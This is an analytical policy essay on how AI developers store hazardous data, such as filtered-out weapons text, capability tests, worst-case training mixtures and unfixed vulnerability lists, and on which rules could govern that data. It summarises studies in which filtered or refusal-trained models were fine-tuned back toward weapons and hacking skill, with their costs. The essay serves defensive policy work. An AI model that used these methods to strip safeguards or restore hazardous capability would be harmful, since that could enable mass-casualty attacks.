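# Governing the retention of hazardous datasets inside AI developers

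## The hazardous data AI developers hold and why they keep it

A hazardous dataset is one that could materially help someone cause mass harm, either directly or by being used to train an AI model. Companies that build large AI models collect and create such data in their normal work, including text about pathogens and chemical weapons, tests of whether a model could help an attacker, and details of unfixed software flaws. Retention means keeping a dataset after finishing the task it was meant for, or without ever using it.

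*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, that aimed to keep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of a language model. Such a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first round of training on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The team wanted a classifier, a program that scores each document for harmfulness. It had no examples labelled "harmful" and "harmless" with which to compare candidate classifiers, so it made some by having a version of Claude that does not refuse requests answer hazardous questions from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. The team also compiled a list of names that call for extra caution. It built a "canary" model by fine-tuning (training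 an existing model further, on a smaller dataset) on harmful documents, since text that such a model predicts unusually well is probably harmful too. The team then used its chosen classifier to score the whole pretraining dataset, read samples of the flagged documents and agreed that they were harmful, and removed every document above a chosen score. New models trained on the remaining text did worse on the weapons questions and about as well on nearly everything else.

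Chen and colleagues do not report whether Anthropic deleted the removed documents, where they are, or who can open them. They do report training twin models on the unfiltered text for comparison, so the documents must have stayed available at least until that training finished. The project also produced model-written hazardous answers, the list of names, and a model whose training data included harmful documents.

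Should AI developers be free to keep hazardous data as they like, or should they face rules on custody, access, inventory and destruction? The United States has applied similar rules to dangerous pathogens since 2003, and it has asked biologists to review research that others could misuse. Both efforts have long records that include failures, as do the intelligence agencies that lost control of the cyberattack tools they were storing. Applying this experience to AI developers requires some idea of what they hold, and outsiders know little. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, on the large companies: "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." Biderman attributes this to competition and worry about copyright claims. For most kinds of hazardous data, a few company publications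 show that the data existed at some point, but nearly everything about its later storage is inference.

### Text that developers filter out of training

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material before a model's main training run so that the model does not learn it. The removed documents make up a filtered-out corpus. OpenAI also filtered the data for two open-weight models, whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download and modify. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes using filters from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o to screen out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

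Neither company explains in these publications what it did with the removed text. The one hint comes from Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who list ways in which an attacker might get more out of the model than they did. One is further pretraining, for instance "adding back the documents filtered during our CBRN redaction". This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the documents still existed or that OpenAI could easily collect them again.

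A developer can also keep a filtered-out corpus without storing it separately. If the developer has its original web crawl and the classifier's scores, anyone with access to both can reassemble the hazardous part by selecting the high-scoring documents. Deleting a separate copy would then not remove the data. It is not public whether any developer works this way, but it would be an ordinary way to run a data pipeline.

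Some other developers chose not to train their models on virology data at all, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who co-authored a proposal to control a narrow band of pathogen data, told Axios that these developers are making a "best guess" about what to leave out because they lack expert guidance. Whether they still hold the data depends on when they excluded it. A team that downloads viral data and then excludes it has a filtered-out corpus, while a team that never downloads it has nothing to retain. Either team could publicly say "we excluded viral data."

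### Labelled examples, tests and answer keys

Sets of labelled examples are smaller than filtered-out corpora and more concentrated in hazardous material. A filtered-out corpus contains everything that crossed a threshold, including false alarms, whereas Chen and colleagues generated every "harmful" document to answer a hazardous question. Some of those answers may be wrong, as model-written answers often are. Any developer with a hazard classifier probably has a similar set, because classifiers usually learn from labelled examples, but the Anthropic set is the one with a published description.

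Developers also test new models for dangerous capabilities, and the tests come with answer keys. Wallace and colleagues describe several of these tests. One, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, consists of long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, each with a detailed marking scheme. For another, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write down laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then write questions about what happens when a step goes wrong. OpenAI collected more than 100 protocols and kept 52, with three questions each.

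The other protocols, about half of what the experts wrote, are as clear an example as any in the public record of data that may have been kept without being used. It is less clear how hazardous they are. Wallace and colleagues call most of their tests benign proxies, meaning that they measure skills an attacker would need without asking about an attack, and the protocols came out of ordinary laboratory work. Still, OpenAI commissioned them because they are not on the internet. Much other test material is already public. WMDP, for example, is free to download, so restricting access to one company's copy would protect nobody.

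Testing people also leaves records. To measure specialists' performance on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI gave one question per protocol to 12 biologists with PhDs. The published account gives the trial's size and scoring rule, but we can only infer that OpenAI kept the answers after marking them. Retention is also an inference for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. OpenAI's model card includes red-teaming by outside safety experts, and transcripts of successful attempts would contain the output that safety training is supposed to prevent. Wallace and colleagues also ran four test sets with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, so some of this material is probably held outside the developer.

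### Material for a worst-case model

Once a developer has published a model's weights it cannot take them back, and an attacker can fine-tune the model for harm. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm itself to estimate the worst an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

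For biology they assembled a mixture:

- public datasets, WMDP among them
- internal ones, including a set on tacit laboratory knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific
- biological protocols from the internet into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for the trainee to find
- data for training the model to search the web
- the data that had taught it not to refuse

The hacking set came from 264 competition puzzles in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering.

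The result was reassuring by the standards of the time. The tuned model improved a good deal in biology but on average stayed below OpenAI's own o3, and it barely improved at hacking. The paper describes the training data as fairly small and patchy, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. But it also notes that assembling some of the biology sets takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have. OpenAI has already done that work, so the assembled mixture is more useful to an attacker than a list of its public ingredients. OpenAI created the tuned models for internal use and did not release them. It has not published a deletion date for the training mixture or the tuned weights.

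### Flagged conversations

Users create hazardous data too. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the provider's logs may hold both the request and the model's answer. Published retention periods exist for these logs, but not for the company-made datasets above.

Under the consumer terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it. If automated systems flag the conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has since June 2026 kept every prompt and output from its most capable models for 30 days, flagged or not, on every platform that offers those models. Business customers cannot opt out while using them. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes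 the data automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal requirement prevents this. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon differ on whether to keep customer conversations to detect misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system, then in testing with early customers, that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without retaining the customer's data. If the system works well enough, detecting misuse will no longer be a reason to keep the conversations.

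The data's influence can also outlast the retention periods. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its trust-and-safety models on flagged conversations, which become labelled examples. Deleting the original conversation does not change the trained model. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges that when a user withdraws permission to train on ordinary chats, the data remains in models already trained on it.

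### Software flaws that nobody has fixed

By far the best-documented hazardous dataset held by an AI developer is Anthropic's list of security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic uses its models to find these flaws, and does much of this work under Project Glasswing, a programme that gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models. Attackers can directly exploit unfixed flaws in widely used software, so a list of thousands is hazardous until the flaws are fixed.

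By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's running totals, its models had produced 37,966 candidate software flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, well over half of them directly and without that outside review, and knew of 629 patches. Candidates are accumulating faster than people can review them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in early October, Anthropic reported just over 29,000 candidates, about 6,000 of them reviewed, and named human checking as the bottleneck. The company also acknowledges holding confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported, for the same reason.

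Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public ledger that accompanies the totals. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the company writes a file with the technical details and the steps to reproduce the problem, then publishes a hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Until the maintainer is told of the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity rating after it sends the report, and the software's name when the disclosure window closes. Readers can then compute the hash themselves to confirm that Anthropic has not altered the record. Hashes stay on the ledger permanently, even for findings that Anthropic withdraws.

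Anthropic's ledger of security flaws reveals almost nothing hazardous about the flaws it lists, and outsiders have used it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 were with maintainers, 193 awaited reporting, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity's 217 is far below Anthropic's figure of 629 for the same date because he counted only ledger entries marked fixed, while Anthropic counts all the patches it knows of. Anthropic has also had to correct its own figures. Three of its totals fell between October and November after it found that many reported findings were duplicates.

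The danger of this collection is disputed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent and judged that 19 described no vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with the 94.2% confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 published flaws to Anthropic and finds that attackers have used two. But those 442 are public and many have patches, so they are less worrying than the flaws nobody outside has seen.

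Anthropic sets a deadline for publishing the software flaws that Claude finds, counted from the day it reports a flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens that deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. Flaws still waiting for a human reviewer have no deadline, and some reports had already passed the old 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* governs when to report and publish flaws, but it has no provisions on how to store unreported ones, who inside the company may read them, or when to delete the files.

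There are published retention periods for user conversations and a deadline for publishing software flaws after they are reported. The publications that document filtered-out text, classifier examples, capability tests, worst-case training mixtures and trial records give no rule for retaining or deleting them, though the companies may well have internal rules.

### Why developers keep it

The simplest reason developers keep hazardous data is to maintain their filters. When a classifier misses something, the developer has to train it on new examples, then test it on the old ones to see whether it has got worse anywhere. This justifies keeping a labelled set, but it is a weaker argument for keeping everything the filter removed, since a sample would be enough for most checks.

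Tests are worth keeping because developers need to reuse them. A TroubleshootingBench score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other models and of the 12 biologists on the same questions. The tests also need to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. OpenAI even blocked websites that carried solutions while its model trained on the hacking puzzles.

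Audits are another reason to keep hazardous data. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the worst-case testing and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Anyone who later wanted to check that conclusion would need the tests and probably the tuned model. Anthropic's ledger also gives the company a reason to keep files, because if it deleted one before revealing it, the hash would remain but nobody could verify anything against it. Finally, a court order or investigation can override almost any deletion schedule. OpenAI promises business customers deletion after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them".

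### Custody, access and inventory

Custody of a dataset means that a named person is responsible for where it is, who guards it and where it may go. For the documents that Chen and colleagues removed, custody would mean that one person at Anthropic could say which storage system holds them and would have to approve any move.

Access covers who may open the data, for what purpose, and what record is kept. The engineer who runs the filter may need the scores for a million documents but not the documents themselves. An outside tester may need to ask a model questions without needing to see the answer key.

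An inventory is a current record of every controlled item and copy, checked against what is actually there. This check is hard for data because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a theft may leave nothing missing. A complete inventory also includes derivatives, meaning anything made from a dataset that carries some of its hazard. A derivative can be a copy, a summary, a numerical embedding (a string of numbers that encodes what a text is about), or a trained model such as Anthropic's canary or OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss. An inventory that listed the filtered documents but not the canary would miss a model trained on similar text.

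### The two biological regimes

Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a US government list whose possession, use and transfer require registration. US control of them began with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which ordered the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and regulate their transfer between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the controls to possession and use in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which dates its start to 2003. A laboratory that wants a select agent must tell the government which agents it will hold, in which rooms, for what work and who will handle them, and inspectors visit before it receives a certificate. Everyone with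 access must pass an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. A national database tracks who holds which agents, and each transfer needs prior approval. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, release or loss, which includes any failure to account for the material. A laboratory that wants to leave the programme must document that it destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered holder. At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 registered entities and 8,902 people with approved access.

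Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. US policy on DURC covers knowledge as well as material, which makes it a closer parallel for datasets. In 2012 the government set out duties for the agencies that fund research, and in 2014 for the institutions that carry it out. Under those rules, scientists working with any of 15 listed agents and toxins had to assess whether an experiment fell into one of seven categories, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If it did, a committee at their institution decided whether the work was of concern and drew up a plan to limit the risk. A broader policy followed in 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 called for its revision or replacement. The obligations came with federal research money, so they did not apply to companies that took none. The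 scientist who wanted to do a project was also the first to judge whether it was dangerous.

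## How much danger a stored dataset adds

The main argument against controlling stored copies is that most of the text developers filter out of training came from the public web and is still there. Marginal risk, the danger a dataset adds beyond what is already available elsewhere, is close to zero for a page that anyone can find with a search engine. If Anthropic deleted every document that Chen and colleagues filtered out, the originals would stay online.

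Much of the text that developers filter out of training data is harmless, because they would rather remove too much than too little. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biology that could help with weapons out of the training data of several language models. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main dataset. On a smaller dataset, they also ran a classifier over the flagged documents, and it cleared nearly half.

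The sorting is also not very expensive. The whole pipeline ran for a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 to rent at $4 per chip-hour. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed. But they published the filtering code and started from a public web dataset, so anyone with that budget could probably rebuild most of the withheld set.

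This is a good argument against a blanket rule for filtered-out corpora. It doesn't apply to data that was never public, such as the laboratory protocols that OpenAI commissioned. It also covers only reading the corpus, but a thief could train a model on it. A developer filters a model so that anyone who obtains the model can't get weapons knowledge from it. If the same people also get the removed text, they may be able to train the knowledge back in. How much the stored copy matters depends on how much the filter achieved and how hard it would be to undo without that copy.

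### What filtering achieves

In Anthropic's experiment, the effect was small. Chen and colleagues chose a small fine-tuned model as their classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents without flagging many harmless ones.) Prompting a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole corpus. Both scores come from test documents that a model had written, and real web pages are messier. When the team added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. The share of the removed text that is hazardous is therefore less certain than the 0.94 score suggests.

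The filter Chen and colleagues chose lowered accuracy on the WMDP weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25% on these four-option questions, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. That lead was already small. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the same test. Chen and colleagues used a medium-sized model that knew little about weapons with or without the filter, so their result is weak evidence of how much the removed text would help someone training a strong model.

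Filtering training data seems to matter more as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. These models were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve related biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

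Token filtering would leave a developer with the original documents and a label marking each hazardous passage, rather than a set of removed documents. Those labels would be a better guide to the hazardous parts of the web than whole documents, and the developer might not think of them as a dataset.

### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of filtering training data survives hostile fine-tuning. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 scientific documents about weapons-related biology, which the makers of WMDP had collected. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the model's weights) and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the documents.

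The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

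Rathi and Radford ran a similar attack with medical papers and got a less impressive result for document removal, the usual method and the one Anthropic used. In their largest model, undoing document removal took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a leading technique for erasing knowledge after training, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that their 10,000 steps are "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two Nvidia H200 chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run costs about $50 and that undoing the filter would cost under $100 in total. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data.

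O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing, though they say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the results of training on it. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material might be harder still to assemble, since WMDP is a fairly harmless proxy. If data is the bigger obstacle, a filter protects an open-weight model mainly by making attackers gather and check the data themselves, and a thief who takes a developer's sorted collection skips that work. In this experiment a thief would have gained nothing, because the WMDP documents are available to people who apply for them.

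An attacker can also skip training and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could have found it without the model. This is true of public text, but if only the developer has the text, stealing it would help both the person and the model.

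Models trained on filtered data can still use text they are given later, so developers have another reason to keep what they remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its model on its own servers could let the model search a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. If the removed data served as that database, it would have many users and could leak in more ways than an archived copy.

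### Models trained on viruses

Some specialised biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and their developers have filtered training data too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises two cases. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks after its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

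Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 would escape immunity. The excluded data therefore helped, but we can't tell from this whether it restored all the ability that filtering had removed because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. The attacker also may not need all of the data. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests AI models, worked with Princeton and others and reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models, and that common techniques can recover it.

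Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made the missing comparison with a different family of models. Their models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a public database of protein sequences and others on the same database with some or all viral proteins removed. They tried several filters, the broadest removing all viral proteins and their close relatives and the narrowest removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

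The filters worked, and worked better in larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed, which suggests that these models need data from a family to perform well on it.

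The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, which restored performance at every model size. Restoring the largest model cost the most, but still took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79. These figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins, since most of the data is public, but warn that it may not be for other kinds of data. Because of the expense, they trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are less certain than the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

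In a further test, they fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. An attacker without the removed data can therefore recover some of the lost ability but not all of it, and the remaining gap is the ability that the data adds. In the case of viral sequences that are already public, an attacker can get the data without stealing it.

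These scores measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody can reliably convert them into a risk of harm. Like O'Brien and colleagues, the team still withheld the removed data, along with the model weights and fine-tuning code, even though every sequence came from a public source.

### Hacking skills

Removing text about cyberattacks does less. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after cutting cyberattack material from its training so that the model would not make freely available hacking tools stronger. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

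| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts reduced K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 by only about a sixth. Part of the reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking would have carried over. Exploiting software flaws also probably depends heavily on programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, and general programming skill is not that kind of knowledge.

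Stealing the cyberattack text that Moonshot removed would gain an attacker little, because anyone who wants a better hacking model than K3.1 Pro can download DeepSeek's. However, Moonshot had to train a version of the model with that text included to test it. If it still has those weights, they would be more useful to a thief than the text.

### Which holdings add the most

Of the holdings that developers have described, lists of unfixed software flaws probably add the most danger, because an attacker can use them without training a model. The CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017 as Vault 7 were a similar holding. An entry becomes less dangerous as users install the fix or attackers find the flaw themselves. Anthropic gave discovery by attackers as its reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines, and an open model that solves 81% of exploit tasks will speed up such discovery.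 If Stenberg's poor opinion of the reports he received holds more widely, many entries are also worthless, but a thief with thousands of entries needs only a few good ones.

Functional data records what a pathogen does, such as how a genetic change affects its ability to spread, whereas a sequence records only what it is made of. Bloomfield and colleagues rank most functional data above plain sequences on their proposed five-tier scale for pathogen data. They argue that cells and whole organisms are too complex and noisy to predict such effects reliably from a genome. If so, a model trained on public sequences would lack information that only laboratory work can supply. They admit the evidence for this is thin. Several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if models can generalise that well from plain sequences, the scale would need revising.

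Bloomfield and colleagues focus on newly created data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers. The marginal-risk argument supports this focus, because restricting access to one copy of a published dataset achieves very little. The large language-model companies have not said whether they hold unpublished functional data on pathogens.

It is harder to judge how much danger original material from experts adds. OpenAI's laboratory protocols are original but fairly ordinary, while its marking scheme for questions on the stages of creating a biological threat is closer to what an attacker would want. Stealing such material would save an attacker the money needed to commission it, and also the need to recruit specialists and give them a plausible reason for the request, which some of them might report.

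The hazardous answers that Chen and colleagues generated to test their classifiers are less worrying than they sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, wrote them, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. An attacker can fine-tune away an open model's refusals and have it write similar answers. Model-written data tends to lose its marginal risk as open models catch up with the model that wrote it.

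Sorted web text adds danger by saving whoever obtains it the work of sorting, so the added danger depends on who that is. A foreign intelligence service that can break into Anthropic could sort web pages itself. But if an employee leaks the corpus, or a thief posts it online, it reaches people who could never have done the sorting. Storing the classifier's scores with the documents makes the corpus more useful to them, because they can take the highest-scoring thousandth and ignore the false positives. Copies of tests that are already public, such as WMDP, add the least danger.

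### Stolen data compared with stolen weights

Developers and governments worry more about the theft of model weights than of datasets, and for a company's best model they are probably right. A thief can use stolen weights as soon as they have the hardware to run them, while a stolen dataset also needs a model. The weights contain all of the model's abilities, including the general ability that the developer spent heavily to build and possibly weapons knowledge.

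Someone who steals hazardous data also needs a capable model to use it with, but that is less of a barrier than it used to be. Several strong models are free to download, and their safeguards don't do much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American government institutes ran before Moonshot published K3's weights. According to Forkast, the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits. Stolen data may also stay useful longer than stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025, so stolen weights soon lose much of their advantage, whereas a good set of laboratory measurements becomes more useful as the free models improve.

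Datasets are also much smaller than model weights. Forkast gives the size of K3's weights as 1.4 terabytes. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models total about 150 million tokens, or roughly 600 megabytes at four characters per token, less than a two-thousandth the size of K3's weights. Everything their strictest filter removed from the main dataset would take up perhaps 170 gigabytes, assuming documents of average length. OpenAI's 52 protocols would probably fit in an email. A developer that watches for very large transfers might catch someone stealing weights but miss someone stealing data.

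Theft is most dangerous when the thief takes both a filtered model's weights and the documents removed from its training data. If the thief takes only the weights, the filter still limits what they can do, just as it would if the developer had published the model. The removed documents let the thief undo that protection. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein models by fine-tuning the restored 3-billion-parameter model and its unfiltered counterpart on the same laboratory measurements. The two ended within 0.001 of each other on viral tests. An unfiltered twin is therefore about as useful to a thief as the filtered model, the removed data and $80 of computing. Developers who train unfiltered twins for comparison, as Chen and colleagues did, should guard them at least as carefully as the removed data.

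Open-weight developers have already released one half of that combination, the model. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so whatever protection OpenAI's filtering provides depends on attackers not having the right biology data. OpenAI's stored copy of the removed text, if it has one, is therefore more sensitive than the same text would be at a company that keeps its weights private. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that if researchers adequately control the data needed for hostile fine-tuning, there is less reason to worry about releasing models openly. This could work for new laboratory measurements that exist in few places, but not for text that is still on the web.

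### The missing measurement

Nobody has published a measurement of how much an attacker would gain by stealing a developer's own filtered-out corpus. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a separate curated dataset, not the documents they had removed. Maiwald and colleagues did put back exactly what they had removed, but that data was public protein sequences, not text. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning for future work. Wallace and colleagues mentioned adding the filtered-out documents back to gpt-oss but did not test it.

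A developer could directly test how much risk a stored corpus adds by fine-tuning one copy of a filtered model on that corpus and another on the best data a skilled outsider could collect from public sources with a fixed budget. The difference between their scores on biological tests would be the corpus's marginal risk, at least as far as the tests measure danger. A small difference would justify leaving filtered web text out of any new rules, and a large one would justify treating it like unpublished laboratory data. OpenAI is well placed to run this test because it has a filtered model, a set of biology tests, expert scores to compare against and, if it kept them, the removed documents.

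## Existing rules on holding dangerous information

Legislators wrote the recent AI laws to protect model weights, and these affect stored data only incidentally. Older laws directly control some kinds of information, including nuclear secrets, material useful to terrorists and images of child abuse. One of these older laws already requires technology companies to store illegal files securely and limit which employees can open them.

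### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. One is cybersecurity, but only the practices that "secure unreleased model weights" from tampering or transfer. None of the ten concerns training data, test material or documents that a developer has filtered out.

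The incident rules have the same gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Theft of a filtered-out corpus counts only if it later leads to a catastrophe involving a frontier model. If a thief used the corpus to train a small biology model, the developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, even after an attack.

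SB 53 also contains a marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information in a model's answers if much the same information is publicly available from another source. A legislature that accepts this reasoning for a model's answers would probably accept it for stored copies of web pages too.

SB 53 could still place a binding duty on a developer's datasets, because it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and bars materially false statements about compliance. If Anthropic's framework said it would delete filtered-out documents after a year, California could enforce that commitment. But a developer can remove such a commitment at any time, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

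New York's RAISE Act is now nearly the same as California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording on unreleased model weights. It requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also exempts academic institutions, which California does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

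The computing threshold matters more than that exemption. ESM3 and Evo 2, the biology models whose developers left out viral data, each took only one to three per cent of 10²⁶ operations to train. Neither state's law would cover their developers based on those models, even though the measured effects of filtering and restoring training data are clearest for biological data.

### The European code of practice

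The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply with the Act by other means, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

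The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the most detailed custody rules in any AI instrument, which cover model parameters. A signatory keeps an internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased model parameters. It encrypts the parameters, sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, reviews access at least every six months, and runs background checks on staff who could obtain them. Most of these rules would also work for hazardous datasets.

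The chapter mainly discusses training data as something to filter or check for tampering. It gives filtering as an example of a safety measure, so it encourages developers to create corpora of filtered-out data without telling them how to look after them. Some of its general security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on portable drives, would protect any dataset on the same network. Outside evaluators must also have suitable information security, which should help protect test questions that a developer shares with them.

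The security commitment ends when a developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them, and it never applies to a model that is weaker than one already free to download. This makes sense for weights, since there is no point in guarding what is already public, but it is backwards for data, because documents filtered out of a model's training data become more sensitive once the model is public.

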